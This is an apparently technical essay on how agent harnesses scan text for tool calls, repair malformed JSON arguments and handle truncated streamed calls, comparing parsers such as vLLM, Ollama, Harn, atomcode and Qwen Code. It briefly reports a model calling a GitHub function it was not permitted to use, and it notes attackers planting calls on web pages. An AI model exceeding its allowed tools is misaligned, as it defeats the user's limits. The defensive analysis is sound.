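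Parsers for other models differ on whether they accept tool calls inside the reasoning markers. vLLM's parser for Salesforce's xLAM models accepts JSON from inside them. The MiniMax parser in EasyDeL, another library for running models, deletes any calls inside them before it parses the rest. Switching models can therefore change what happens to a call that the model drafted in its reasoning and then rejected, even if the application's own code stays the same.

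### What a small number of quoted calls can do

Published figures don't show how often models quote tool calls in real use, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a harness receives 100,000 replies. In 2,000 of them the model has put a real call in the text field, and in another 100 it has quoted one. A scanner that runs every call it finds will rescue the 2,000 real calls but also run the 100 quoted ones. These unintended calls make up 4.8% of the calls it runs, or one for every thousand replies.

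The average hides a difference between tools. Users rarely need a warning about reading a file, whereas models often explain or advise against commands. Suppose the calls divide like this:

| Tool | Real calls | Quoted calls | Quoted share of calls found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 1,900 | 40 | 2.1% |
| Run a command | 100 | 60 | 37.5% |
| Total | 2,000 | 100 | 4.8% |

More than a third of the commands that the scanner finds are quotations, which leaves about 1.7 real commands for each quoted one. For file reads, the ratio is 47.5 to one. Scanning for reads is therefore worthwhile as long as the average harm of running a quoted read is less than 47.5 times the average benefit of rescuing a real one. For commands, the limit is only about 1.7 times the benefit. An unwanted read usually wastes a moment, though it can expose a secret if the agent then sends the contents elsewhere. An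 unwanted command can delete a week's work, while rescuing a real one may save no more than the time the model would take to write the call again.

With these numbers, a harness that searched the text only for file reads would still recover 95% of the real calls and run none of the 60 quoted commands. The tools in PDE-Agents could be divided in a similar way. Listing recent simulation runs by mistake would do little harm, but mistakenly starting a sweep over many parameters could occupy the hardware for hours.

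The figures above describe what models quote in ordinary use, so a harness that reads untrusted pages can't rely on quoted calls being rare. An attacker who plants a call on a web page will also choose the most damaging tool available.

### Harnesses that never search the text

Some harnesses run only structured calls. One example is LiveKit's framework for voice agents, which "deliberately never scrapes tool calls out of text content", according to Wilson (2026), in *Your model isn’t bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*. The stated reasons are that code that had to recognise every model family's syntax would break easily and would interfere with streaming. The policy also prevents the mistakes described above, at least within the framework.

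A call the server fails to recognise doesn't run, and in a voice agent the customer may hear it read aloud, including the markup. As a quick test, Wilson suggests sending the server a request that should trigger a tool and checking whether the call arrives in the structured field or in the text. NVIDIA's *Tool-Calling Reliability for Local Inference* describes the same failure in the agent OpenClaw, where the user sees raw JSON and no tool runs. It recommends using a server with the right parser for the model.

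Users of coding agents run into this too. In *Built-in GLM 5.2 intermittently prints raw tool-call markup*, a Cursor user asked the model to run a harmless test command several times. Sometimes Cursor ran it, and sometimes the call appeared in the chat as text. The automated Roo Code draft change *fix: improve XML tool call error recovery* (roomote, 2026) describes what happens when Grok, Gemini and other models write calls as XML although the agent expects structured ones. The agent returns an error, the model repeats the mistake, and the task gets stuck. The change is meant to break this loop with a more helpful error message.

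Even if a harness never searches text for tool calls, the server usually does, because its tool parser fills the structured field from the model's raw output. Unlike a general scanner, this parser is built for a particular model's format and has access to the model's tokens as well as its text. The tokens can help distinguish a real marker from a quoted one, because many markers are single special tokens, and a model quoting a marker may produce the same characters with ordinary tokens.

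Parsers don't always use this difference. In version 0.11.0, vLLM's parser for DeepSeek-V3.1 looks for the marker's characters in a complete reply, but for the marker's token in a streamed reply. A spelled-out marker can therefore start a tool call in a complete reply but remain plain text in a streamed one. Checking for the token is safer, although a model can also produce the real token when it quotes text containing the marker.

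### Searching under conditions

Between running everything and searching nothing, a harness can accept a call from the text only if it meets certain conditions. Each condition excludes some quotations and some real calls:

| Condition | Quotations it excludes | Real calls it loses | Quotations it still runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name belongs to a declared tool | Ordinary JSON with a `name` field | Calls with a misspelled or altered name | A warning about a real tool |
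| The call is the whole reply | Examples with an explanation around them | Calls introduced by a sentence | An example the user asked to see on its own |
| The reply has exactly one candidate | Comparisons of two calls, and repeated calls | Several calls made at once | A warning with one example |
| The call opens the reply | Examples after an introduction | Calls after an introduction | An explanation that begins with the example |
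| The call is outside any code block | Most examples in documentation style | Calls that the model put in a code block | Examples written as plain text |

Checking the name takes little work, but the check has to use the tools declared for the current request. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026), a post from the research company Answer.AI, describes a Claude Sonnet model that had permission to use only one GitHub function, which lists issues. The model called another, which returned the user's email address, and the call succeeded because the harness looked up the name among all the functions it had loaded. A text scanner with the same fault would let a quoted call reach tools that the model wasn't permitted to use.

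Ollama responded to its repeated calls by making its parser consider where JSON appears before treating it as a call. The new parser gets the marker that precedes a call from each model's template and looks for it in the reply. Some models omit the marker, but Ollama had seen this only at the start of a reply, so the parser accepts JSON without a marker only there. It would miss a call like the one in ZeroClaw's test, which follows a short sentence. This position rule also works only if the template has a marker. In version 0.9.0, if the template had none, the parser kept trying to read JSON as calls throughout the reply, and it didn't check the tool's name.

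Developers can also loosen these conditions over time. Harn, a programming language with a built-in agent loop, accepts a call only if it names a known tool, starts a line and has an object as its argument. According to older comments in its parser, Harn also skips calls in code blocks and refuses to run any call without the proper tag, but the current code does neither. The developers explain in a newer comment that skipping code blocks lost about 24% of real calls, because models often wrap calls in them. That would be 480 calls in the example with 2,000 real calls. The comment doesn't include how they measured the figure, so it may not hold for other models. They dropped the tag rule because weaker models kept sending the same untagged call and never made progress. Harn now runs such a call and tells the model to use the tag next time.

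Harn has a separate tag for prose, where the model can quote a call safely because the parser doesn't search the text inside. But if the model omits that tag and warns against a command by writing it in Harn's call syntax on its own line, the call meets every condition and runs. Harn then saves the call in the conversation history in its proper tag, without the warning, so on the next turn it looks to the model like an ordinary tool call it made.

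Combining conditions makes a parser less likely to mistake an example for a real call, but can't rule it out. A user might write, "Show me the call that would delete `notes.txt`, and nothing else." A correct answer names a declared tool, contains one candidate call and has no other text. It is identical to the reply of a model that is trying to delete the file, so no rule based only on the reply can distinguish the two.

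A harness can still apply stricter rules to calls found in text than to structured ones if it tracks where each call came from. The parser in selfware, another Rust agent, records whether it found a call in the structured field, in XML tags, in a JSON block or in other Markdown. A harness could use that label to run file reads found in text automatically but ask the user before running commands found there.

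## How JSON repair works and where it guesses

After a harness finds a tool call, the arguments may still be invalid JSON. Many harnesses then run a repair program on them. Some errors require more guessing than others, and the text alone may not be enough to determine the correct repair.

### The basic algorithm

A repair program reads the text one character at a time. It keeps a stack of the brackets that are still open, and a flag for whether it is inside a string. The flag matters because a comma between two fields is punctuation, while a comma in a file name belongs to the name. This simplified version handles the common errors:

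```
repair(text):
    remove a code fence around the text
    stack = [];  quote = none
    for each character c:
        if quote is not none:                     # inside a string
            if c is a backslash:     copy c and the next character
            elif c is a line break:  write \n
            elif c == quote and the next visible character
                 is , : } ] or the end of the text:
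                                     write ";  quote = none
            elif c is ":             write \"     # part of the value
            else:                    copy c
        elif c starts a comment:     skip the comment
        elif c is ' or ":            write ";  quote = c
        elif c is { or [:            copy c;  push c onto the stack
        elif c is } or ]:            drop a comma just before c;  copy c;  pop the stack
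        elif c starts a bare word:   copy the word, in quotes unless it is
                                     a number, true, false or null
        else:                        copy c
    if quote is not none:            write "
    drop a final comma;  close the brackets left on the stack, newest first
```

The input `{path: 'notes.txt', "lines": [1, 2,]` has an unquoted key, a single-quoted value, a trailing comma and no closing brace.

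| Text read | What the program does | Brackets open afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `{` | Copies it | `{` |
| `path` | Writes `"path"`, since this is a bare word | `{` |
| `'notes.txt'` | Writes `"notes.txt"`. A comma follows the second quote, so the string ends there | `{` |
| `"lines"` | Copies it | `{` |
| `[1, 2,` | Copies it | `{` `[` |
| `]` | Deletes the comma before it, then copies it | `{` |
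| End of text | Writes `}` | None |

The result is `{"path": "notes.txt", "lines": [1, 2]}`, and both values are as the model wrote them.

Deciding whether a quotation mark ends a string is harder. In `{"text": "a 5" pipe"}`, a letter follows the quote after `5`, so the program keeps that quote as part of the text. But in `{"code": "print("a", "b")"}`, a comma follows the quote after `a`, so the program ends the string there and cuts the code argument to `print("a`.

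### Different programs, different values

Baccianella's *json_repair* (2025), a Python library, tries the standard JSON parser first and repairs the text only if that fails. It adds missing quotes, commas and brackets, removes comments and surrounding prose, and can fill a missing value with `null` or an empty string. Because it removes prose, using it on a whole reply amounts to fallback extraction, with the same risk of running a call that the model only quoted. If the text is too broken to repair, the library returns an empty string. A strict mode raises an error for missing colons, duplicate keys and other ambiguous structures.

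Baccianella justifies the library by arguing that models' mistakes are "simple enough to be fixed without destroying the content". The documentation also warns that if developers skip the initial parse, *json_repair* may change values in JSON that was already valid.

*jsonrepair*, a JavaScript library, accepts more notations, including Python's `None` and `True`, curly quotation marks and MongoDB data types. It looks ahead and back in the text, and sometimes goes back into its output to insert a comma. It throws an error if it can't fix a problem. It also turns JSON objects on separate lines into one array. This is useful for log files, but it would merge two sets of tool arguments into a list.

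Some agents also include their own repair code. *atomcode-core*, part of a coding agent for the terminal, tries a normal parse, then a general repair, then an extractor for its `edit_file` tool. As a last resort, it searches the text for anything that looks like a key-value pair. It leaves a valid empty object alone, and if it recovers nothing, it returns the original text so that the tool can report the real error.

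However, the general repair in atomcode doesn't keep track of strings. The table compares it with *jsonrepair-rs*, a Rust port of the JavaScript library. The results follow from the two programs' source code.

| Malformed arguments | Value from jsonrepair-rs | Value from atomcode |
|---|---|---|
| `{"pattern": "app\.rs"}` | `app.rs` | `app\.rs` |
| `{"pattern": "[0-9]{2,}",}` | `[0-9]{2,}` | `[0-9]{2}` |
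| `{'text': 'don't'}` | `don"t` | None; the tool reports an error |

In the `app\.rs` example, the model wrote a search pattern without doubling the backslash. atomcode adds the second backslash, which preserves the pattern. The Rust port deletes the backslash, so the dot matches any character. atomcode does worse with the digits example. Its rule for stray commas removes the one after the closing quote, as it should, but also the one inside the pattern, so a search for two or more digits becomes a search for exactly two. The Rust port escapes any quote that it doesn't treat as the end of the string, and this turns the apostrophe in "don't" into a double quotation mark.

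atomcode's last-resort search can damage values that were correct. A Windows path such as `C:\new` appears in JSON as `C:\\new`. The search converts `\n` to a line break before it deals with double backslashes, so if some other error in the arguments triggers it, the path breaks in two. It also turns an unquoted `null` into the text "null".

The extractor for `edit_file` can reverse an explicit choice. Suppose the model wants to change one occurrence of some code and forgets to escape the inner quotes:

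```json
{"replace_all": false, "file_path": "a.py",
 "old_string": "set("off")", "new_string": "set(true)"}
```

The extractor recovers the file name and both pieces of code. For `replace_all`, it checks only whether the word `true` appears anywhere after that key. The word appears in the new code, so the repaired call sets `replace_all` to true and the tool would change every match in the file.

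The order of the steps also affects which errors a program accepts. atloop, another agent, lists six parsing strategies, but its code stops with an error if it finds a complete pair of outer brackets outside a code block and can't parse the text between them. A stray comma in an object there therefore causes an error, even though it is safer to repair than a missing bracket. An object that lacks its last bracket gets past this check and reaches *json_repair*, if the library is installed.

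### One missing quote, two calls

Better code would remove many of these errors, but some malformed text has no single correct repair. Suppose a tool deletes files. It takes a list containing a folder and, optionally, a year, and if there is a year it deletes only that year's files. The model writes `{"args": ["budget, 2026]}`, with one quotation mark missing. The mark could go in two places:

```
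{"args": ["budget", 2026]}    delete the files from 2026 in the folder "budget"
{"args": ["budget, 2026"]}    delete everything in the folder "budget, 2026"
```

Both are valid, and each is one character away from what the model wrote.

Let *s* be malformed text, and let *C*(*s*) be the set of valid documents that differ from *s* by at most *k* inserted or deleted characters. Suppose *C*(*s*) contains two documents, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that denote different actions. A model might produce *s* as a malformed version of *d*₁ on one occasion and of *d*₂ on another. A repair rule whose only input is *s* must return the same result both times, so it is wrong at least once.

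Choosing at random doesn't avoid this. A rule that picks *d*₁ with probability *p* is wrong with probability 1 − *p* when *d*₁ is correct and at least *p* when *d*₂ is correct, so in one of these cases it is wrong at least half the time. Knowing which reading is more common helps, but if *d*₁ is correct 95% of the time, always picking it still leads to the wrong action in one repair out of twenty.

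The argument depends on *k*. With *k* = 2, even `{"path": "notes.txt",}` can be repaired in ways that name different files, since one edit can delete the comma and the other can delete a letter of the file name. It seems reasonable to use the smallest *k* that yields a valid document. Here that is 1, and the only possible action is to read `notes.txt`.

The nearest valid document isn't always the one the model intended, though. If the deletion tool had named arguments, the model might write `{"path": "budget, year: 2026}`. Adding one double quote before the closing brace makes the whole of `budget, year: 2026` the path. It takes three added quotes to get a path of `budget` and a year of `2026`, but a model that sometimes leaves its keys unquoted could easily have meant that.

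Existing programs disagree about both texts. The pseudocode above would run the string to the end and include the brackets in the folder's name. If a string never closes and the text ends in a bracket or similar character, *jsonrepair-rs* goes back and ends the string at the first delimiter, so it produces the folder `budget` and the year 2026 from either text. For the named arguments, atomcode returns the path `budget, year: 2026}`. For the list, it returns the text `["budget`, which matches neither reading.

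The rule can also change between releases. Socket, a company that checks software packages, has a *jsonrepair* page with a version comparison showing that 3.6.1 changed the condition for going back. Version 3.6.0 appears to have gone back whenever a closing quote was missing. A minor update could therefore turn the same malformed text into a different call.

A program can avoid guessing by acting only where all the possible repairs agree. *Certified Panic Mode* (Nidhögg, 2026) applies this idea to lexers, which split source code into units such as names and numbers and must find a place to resume after an error. Its method looks for positions where a new unit begins under every possible repair of the damaged text before them. It counts only repairs that let the lexer scan correctly through a nearby stretch of text, which serves as evidence. In tests on deliberately damaged files, all 40,885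 answers were correct when the evidence was undamaged, but only 1,589 of 5,595 were correct when it was damaged.

For tool calls, the equivalent rule would be to run a repaired call only if every document in *C*(*s*) denotes the same action. The call with the stray comma passes this test at *k* = 1, and the deletion fails it. The narrow repair in the game experiment by Xie and colleagues applied a similar rule by requiring a single complete move in the reply.

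Information from outside *s* can also settle the question. INTACT, the tool from Yang and colleagues, works on calls that were correct when the model emitted them, so it can compare each later version with the original. In a test with deliberately introduced faults, it restored every call that had changed at the first four hops and refused the 13 that it could not get through the final parser unchanged. A program can't make this comparison when it repairs output that was malformed when the model emitted it, because there is no correct original.

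### Repairs sorted by risk

An edit's effect on the arguments' values is a better guide to its risk than the number of characters it changes.

| Effect on the values | Examples | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All stay the same | Deleting a stray comma, removing a comment or code fence, putting quotes around a key | Little, if the program keeps track of strings |
| A boundary moves | Adding a missing closing quote, treating a quote as part of the text | One argument absorbs another or loses its end |
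| Content appears or disappears | Filling a gap with `null`, deleting a broken field, closing a document that a token limit cut off | The tool acts on something the model didn't write, or without something it did |

A repair's name doesn't determine its class. Deleting stray commas normally leaves every value alone, but atomcode's version changed a search pattern.

Discarding content is a tempting way to repair JSON because it often produces a valid result. *RepairFormer* (Paul, King and Shokri, 2026) gives the example `{"id": 17, "status" "active"}`, which lacks a colon after `"status"`. Deleting the broken field leaves `{"id": 17}`, while inserting the colon keeps the status. If this were a request to list a customer's active orders, the shortened version might list all of the customer's orders.

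Whether discarding incomplete structures does harm depends on what the document is for. *templar* (2026), a system that builds templates for radiology reports, keeps only the complete structures from invalid output. When one model repeated itself until its output broke off, this fallback recovered 509 template slots, of which only 32 were distinct. A template can still be useful without the slot that broke off, but losing the last argument may turn a tool call into a different request.

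### Why a valid result can still be wrong

Harnesses usually check a repaired call against the tool's schema before running it. A typical check, from *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026), confirms that the required arguments are present, that each has the right type, and that any argument with a fixed list of options matches one of them.

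Schema validation rejects some bad repairs. atomcode's reading of the deletion call fails because `args` should be a list, not a string. The readings with and without a year both pass because the year is optional. If the tool accepted only a folder, the schema would rule out the reading with a year and resolve the ambiguity. The edit call with `replace_all` set to true also passes, as does the altered search pattern, since any text is a valid string. The arguments that can do the most damage, such as paths, commands and patterns, are nearly always strings, which the schema constrains least.

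*When Can Text Replace Vision?* (2026) gives an example from a different task, converting diagrams into JSON. The model's first attempt hit the token limit in the middle of a record. The second, with a higher limit, was complete and fitted the schema, but it contained errors. One box in the diagram had arrows to five others, and the JSON included only two of those arrows and added one that didn't exist. Software that checked only the schema would have recorded a successful recovery.

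### Repair by a second model

Some software sends the malformed text to a language model for correction. `OutputFixingParser` does this in LangChain, a framework for building applications on such models, and *Auto-fixing Output Parser* does it in n8n, for automated workflows. AI SDK, a JavaScript library, attempts a repair when a model calls an unknown tool or gives invalid input, according to its *ToolCallRepairError* documentation. The developer supplies the repair function, and AI SDK passes it the error, the conversation and the tool's schema.

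A model given the conversation can repair a call using context that a fixed rule, which works only from the arguments, doesn't have. For example, if the user asked the agent to clear out this year's files from the budget folder, the model can use that request to work out which deletion call makes sense. Its answer is still a guess, though, and it may also rewrite parts of the call that were fine.

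An example in LangChain's documentation shows how a model can invent a value. The malformed output names the action `search` but gives no search text. The fixing parser returns a valid action with an empty string as its input. The documentation explains that the parser lacks the information to fill in the search text, and recommends another parser that also sends the original prompt to the model.

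Developers try to prevent this with instructions. The repair prompt in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tells the model to preserve a test question's content character for character, except where valid JSON requires a change. *StageWell* (2026), which describes a collection of Chinese support dialogues, asks for minimal edits and adds, "Do not silently reinterpret the content into a new judgment." If the meaning can't be recovered, it tells the model to return the smallest valid object that the script allows. That placeholder may be harmless in a dataset, but for a tool whose arguments are all optional, the smallest valid object is `{}`, and the tool would run with its defaults.

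Software can also limit what the model can change. In *ContractRL* (2026), the repairing model proposes operations such as adding, removing or replacing the value at a named location, and can't rewrite the whole call. A validator checks each operation against the current object and the schema. If an operation doesn't apply, it uses up an attempt and nothing runs. In the paper's tests, adding a missing required field had the lowest retry cost of any repair, at 0.018, while an edit to the wrong location had the full cost of 1.0. Even a repair with a low retry cost can be wrong, because the validator can confirm that a new field has the right type but not that the model meant that value.

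A simple additional check is to require every string in the repaired call to occur in the malformed text. This would catch an invented path, but not a string that ends in the wrong place, because `budget` and `budget, 2026` both occur in the original.

### How often repair restores the content

The closest measurement for JSON comes from Paul and colleagues, who damaged valid files from GitHub and trained a model called RepairFormer to restore them. For JSON files with a single error, 94.44% of its repairs were valid. The average similarity to the original was 99.65%, measured by the number of character changes needed to turn the repaired file into the original.

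Those figures don't show how many files came back exactly right. In the paper's short example with the missing colon, changing the ID from 17 to 11 would still leave a similarity of about 97%, yet a tool would act on the wrong record. In a file of 3,000 characters, the same mistake would lower the similarity by 0.03 percentage points. The damage was also artificial, and models make different mistakes, such as leaving quotes inside code unescaped.

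Counting only successful parses can favor a repair method that loses more content. On an earlier benchmark covering several file formats, an older program called DDMax made 98% of files valid but recovered only 81% of the content, because it repairs files by deleting parts of them. RepairFormer made only 88% of files valid but recovered 94% of the content.

Models' repairs in other formats can also be valid but change the content. *TeXFix-Bench* (2026) tested models on repairing broken document source files. Most repairs that compiled were faithful, but between 13.6% and 18.5% of them, depending on the model, lost or altered a substantial part of the text. Llama 4 Maverick had the third-highest rate of repairs that compiled but was the worst at preserving content. Qwen3.7-max had the lowest rate, but its repairs that compiled preserved content best.

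Results can be far worse than that. *Graph Repairs with Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models fix inconsistencies in a database of linked records. With one way of presenting the data, phi4 and mistral resolved every inconsistency but made no accurate repair. In 98.8% of cases, phi4 deleted the wrong link, which recorded that a person was taking a medication.

The most encouraging result comes from *Beyond Prompts* (2026), which tested actual tool calls. Its method finds a model's recurring mistakes and writes rules that correct them before the call reaches the tool. One rule renames the argument `expression` to `math_expression`, and others unwrap JSON or change a value's type. On a benchmark that compares each call's function name and arguments with the expected ones, better prompts alone raised the score by 5.8 percentage points, and prompts and rules together raised it by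 14.2. These are net gains, so the rules could still have made some calls worse. The scores also don't separate the effect of JSON repair from that of the other corrections.

None of these papers tests *json_repair* or *jsonrepair* on malformed tool calls. A direct test could take valid calls, damage them in the ways models do, and compare the repaired arguments with the originals value by value. It would have to count rejected calls separately from repaired calls that are valid but have the wrong arguments, because only the repaired calls would run.

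## Truncated and fragmented calls that still parse

Partial-parse success starts when a tool call breaks off before the model finishes it. Once a repair program closes any open quotes and brackets, the harness may run the call, and the missing part can change what the tool does.

### How arguments arrive in pieces

Many harnesses stream the model's reply, which means that the server sends each piece of text as soon as the model has generated it. A tool call's arguments then arrive as fragments of one string. The harness adds each fragment to a buffer:

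```
Fragment     Buffer
{"pat        {"pat
h": "n       {"path": "n
otes.        {"path": "notes.
txt"}        {"path": "notes.txt"}
```

In a blog post for the software company Aha!, Kuzmenko (2025) gives a five-character fragment as typical of OpenAI's API. In this example, the buffer isn't valid JSON until the last fragment arrives.

The last fragment of a call may never arrive, because each request has a limit on output tokens and generation stops there, even in the middle of a word. The stop reason should then be `length` in OpenAI's format or `max_tokens` in Anthropic's. Even a short call can be cut off, because any text the model writes before it also counts toward the limit. In *Tool Call Didn't Pass Parameters Properly*, a support thread from the voice-agent platform Vapi, a model had 250 tokens for both its speech and a call with nine arguments. The call broke off before its closing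 brackets and was parsed as an empty object, `{}`, which the customer's server rejected. Vapi's support staff advised a limit of at least 1,000 tokens.

Some programs complete partial JSON on purpose. An interface that shows a document while the model is writing it needs a valid object after every fragment, so it closes the buffer each time and displays the result. A wrong guess disappears with the next fragment. This becomes a problem if the same function also supplies the arguments that the tool runs with. *tiycore 0.1.9*, an agent library in Rust, has such a function for streamed tool calls. It tries a normal parse and, if that fails, completes the text and parses it again. The result doesn't show which parse succeeded.

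### Closing a call that broke off

To repair a truncated call, a program needs only the last steps of the basic algorithm, which close the open string and brackets. The OCaml library *ocaml-ai-sdk* also removes a half-written field before adding the closing brackets.

Suppose an agent wants to delete an old build folder with a tool that runs shell commands, and the reply reaches its token limit in the middle of the path:

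```
Intended:  {"command": "rm -r /home/ana/projects/demo/build"}
Received:  {"command": "rm -r /home/ana
Closed:    {"command": "rm -r /home/ana"}
```

The closed call deletes Ana's whole home directory. It passes schema validation, which requires only a string named `command`, and the check that every repaired string occurs in the malformed text. A guard that allows deletions anywhere under `/home/ana` might also approve it.

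Paths are especially vulnerable to this because they run from the general to the specific. A path cut at a slash names a folder that contains the target. The path above has 29 characters, so a cut can leave 1 to 28 of them. Nine of those 28 remainders name a parent folder, with or without a final slash. The rest, such as `/home/ana/proj`, probably name nothing, so the command would fail. The share of cuts that leave a parent folder may be higher than nine in 28, because a token limit cuts between tokens and token boundaries often fall at slashes.

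Developers disagree about whether to close such calls. In *fix: recover from truncated JSON in tool call arguments*, giulio-leone (2026) proposed doing so in LiveKit's voice-agent framework. Some users of GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's Azure service had reported truncated arguments in about 10% of their tool calls. In one such call, the model had set `success` to true and was explaining why when the text stopped. Closing that string leaves the explanation incomplete but probably does no harm.

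Another developer objected that `{"arr": [{"a": 1` might have been cut off before `"b": 2`. The tool would then run with the wrong arguments, so LiveKit might as well ask the model again. giulio-leone agreed that this could happen but argued that without the repair the user gets nothing, that a retry might break off too, and that validation would stop a call with a missing required field. The last point is true but doesn't cover a shortened string or a missing optional field. A later comment says the repair fixes only syntax "without changing semantic content", which contradicts giulio-leone's concession that the arguments could be wrong.

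### Which cuts leave a trace

A tool call's arguments form a JSON object, so truncation is easy to detect before any repair. Only the last character of a complete object closes its opening brace. If the text stops earlier, that brace is still open, and a strict parser rejects the object wherever the cut falls.

A cut before the first brace is the exception, because it leaves no text. tiycore turns empty text into an empty object. This is sensible for a tool that takes no arguments, but it also makes a call valid when all its arguments have been lost.

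After a program adds the missing closing brackets, counting brackets no longer reveals a truncated call, and only the values can show that something is missing. A truncated string lacks its closing quotation mark, and a truncated `true`, `false` or `null` doesn't match the full word. A number has no end mark of its own, so only the comma, space or bracket after it shows that it is complete. If the call is cut off partway through a number, `12` can arrive as `1`.

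Take a tool that deletes old files. It requires a folder, and accepts an optional maximum number of files and an optional `dry_run` setting that makes it list the files without deleting them. The model is writing this call:

```json
{"folder": "reports", "max_files": 12, "dry_run": true}
```

| Text received | Sign of a cut in the last value | Effect after closing the brackets |
|---|---|---|
| `{"folder": "rep` | No closing quotation mark | Deletes files from a folder named `rep`, if there is one |
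| `{"folder": "reports"` | None | Deletes files with no maximum |
| `{"folder": "reports", "max_files": 1` | None | Deletes one file |
| `{"folder": "reports", "max_files": 12` | None | Deletes up to 12 files |
| `{"folder": "reports", "max_files": 12, "dry_run": tr` | `tr` is not a JSON word | Depends on the repair program |
| `{"folder": "reports", "max_files": 12, "dry_run": true` | None | Lists up to 12 files, as intended |

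The complete call would only have returned a list, but three of these cuts turn it into a real deletion from the right folder. A partial parser could drop any value it can't confirm is complete. That would remove `rep` and the doubtful `1`, but it wouldn't help with the second row, where every value that arrived is complete. If `dry_run` were a required argument, schema validation would catch its loss.

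Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested truncated streams by cutting argument documents at ten points and giving the pieces to six parsers. When the cut fell inside the number 12, LangChain's partial parser closed the object and returned a count of 1. One framework, which the paper does not name, passed on the unparsed text as a string. Python's strict parser and two Go decoders rejected the truncated document. They did not build an attack from this disagreement, but note that one becomes possible if a guard judges an incomplete call.

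The bracket count also casts doubt on a published explanation of a security fix. AI SDK's code for five groups of models with OpenAI-style APIs used to treat a streamed call as finished once the text so far was valid JSON. *fix(security): prevent streaming tool calls from finalizing on parsable partial JSON* (gr2m, 2026) made it wait for the end of the stream. The stated danger was that `{"query": "test", "limit": 10}` might pass through the stage `{"query": "test"}` and lose its limit. A reviewer wrote beside the test, "this argument is not correct". The longer object has a comma where the shorter one has its closing brace, so it never passes through that stage.

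The test streams `{"query": "test"}, "limit": 10}`, which is invalid JSON because of an extra brace. The old code would have run the query without its limit. The new code waits for the whole text, which a strict parser can then reject. So the change prevents an unintended action, but only when the model has written malformed JSON.

### Half-written files in Qwen Code

Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, used to save truncated files without a warning. If a reply reached its token limit while the model was writing a file, the *jsonrepair* library closed the incomplete JSON arguments and the tool saved whatever had arrived. In other cases the repaired call failed validation. The error message left out the token limit, so the model sent the same oversized file and hit the limit again.

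Qwen Code checked the stop reason, which should have revealed the problem. But some providers, including Alibaba's own DashScope, reported `stop`, the value for a normal ending, when the limit had cut the reply short. The field can also be missing, as it was from the streamed responses in *Groq API Bug Report*, a thread on the model host Groq's forum.

sundapeng (2026), in *fix: detect and protect against truncated tool call output*, describes the repair of this fault, which Qwen Code merged on 2 March 2026. It passes information about the cut through four parts of the program:

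1. The streaming parser checks whether the arguments end inside a string or with a bracket still open. It does this on the raw text, whatever the provider reported.
2. If they do, the component that converts the provider's response changes a stop reason of `stop` to `length`.
3. The component that manages the model's turn then marks all of the turn's pending tool calls as truncated.
4. The scheduler, which runs the tools, refuses any marked call that writes or edits a file and tells the model to split the content. It runs other marked calls if their arguments pass validation. If they don't, it adds advice about truncation to the error.

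The first step is the bracket count described above, which works because it runs before the evidence of truncation is lost. Malformed text can still make the count wrong. In `{"text": "a 5" pipe"}`, the unescaped quotation mark after the 5 reverses the count of open strings, so a complete call appears to end inside one. A file write would then be refused needlessly, with misleading advice to split the file. The third step also errs on the side of caution, since it marks calls that the model had completed before the cut.

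sundapeng limits the fix to OpenAI-style APIs, on the grounds that Anthropic's marks the end of each block and never emits truncated calls. Vapi's case makes that doubtful as a general rule. The configuration in that thread names a Claude model, and its truncated call reached the customer's server as an empty object.

### Do other tools fail safely?

The fix refuses only file writes and edits because, in sundapeng's words, "non-edit tools fail safely at worst". This holds fairly well for reading files, since a shortened path usually doesn't match any file and the model gets an error it can act on. In the list of expected results, a truncated `read_file` call accordingly runs as normal.

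It doesn't hold for shell commands. Under the rules above, Qwen Code's shell tool runs a repaired command if it passes validation, and the command that deletes Ana's home directory would pass. A user who has to approve each command might notice the short path, but an unattended agent has no such check.

A shell command can also bring back the fault that the fix removed. Models sometimes create a file by putting its entire text inside a command, between a start marker and an end marker. If the reply breaks off before the end marker, Bash, a common shell, prints a warning but treats the end of the command as the end of the text and saves the incomplete file. With other tools, a truncated reply may send a message without its last paragraph or give a second agent a task without its final restriction.

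Token limits mostly cut off long calls, so truncated file writes are probably far more common than truncated deletions. That may be why the developers dealt with writes first, though how often a fault occurs doesn't determine how much damage it does.

A later proposal, *fix(core): recover from truncated tool calls via multi-turn continuation* (wenshao, 2026), would have Qwen Code first repeat a truncated request with a higher token limit. The first attempt allows about 8,000 tokens, and the second allows 64,000 or the model's own maximum, whichever is larger. If the reply is still cut off, Qwen Code asks the model up to three times to continue from where it stopped. If that also fails, the scheduler refuses truncated writes and edits, as before. The higher limit also applies to shell commands, but the scheduler does not refuse them if they are truncated.

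A review of the proposal showed that the continuation step is of little use for tool calls. The APIs require a tool's result after each call, so a message asking the model to continue can't directly follow a call. wenshao therefore made Qwen Code skip the step whenever the truncated reply contains a call. The same proposal fixes a more dangerous fault, in which Qwen Code retried without clearing the pending calls from the first attempt and so could run them alongside the calls from the second.

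BitFun, another open-source agent, makes almost the opposite choice. Its truncated file writes used to fail as invalid JSON, and its research agent would start again and hit the same token limit. *feat(ai-adapters,agentic): recover Write tool args truncated by max_t…* (nonoqing, 2026) changed this in May 2026. BitFun now closes a truncated write and saves the partial file, with a warning to the model to add the rest in another call. It refuses truncated shell commands and edits with an error message that names the token limit.

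| Truncated call | Qwen Code after March 2026 | BitFun after May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a file | Refuses, and advises splitting the content | Saves the part that arrived, with a warning |
| Edit a file | Refuses | Refuses |
| Run a shell command | Runs it if the repaired arguments pass validation | Refuses |

BitFun's division makes more sense. When a call to write a new file is cut off, the file holds the first part of the intended content, and the model can append the rest. A truncated shell command can be a different command, and an edit whose search text is cut short may match in the wrong place. Completing a truncated write is still risky if the file already exists, because the partial version replaces it and stays there if the model never finishes.

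BitFun also refuses to close text that ends in a comma or a colon, because another field or value should follow. This catches `{"folder": "reports",` but not `{"folder": "reports"`, which has lost the same fields. *ocaml-ai-sdk* instead removes the unfinished field. If the deletion call above stopped after `"dry_run":`, *ocaml-ai-sdk* would drop that setting and leave a call that performs a real deletion.

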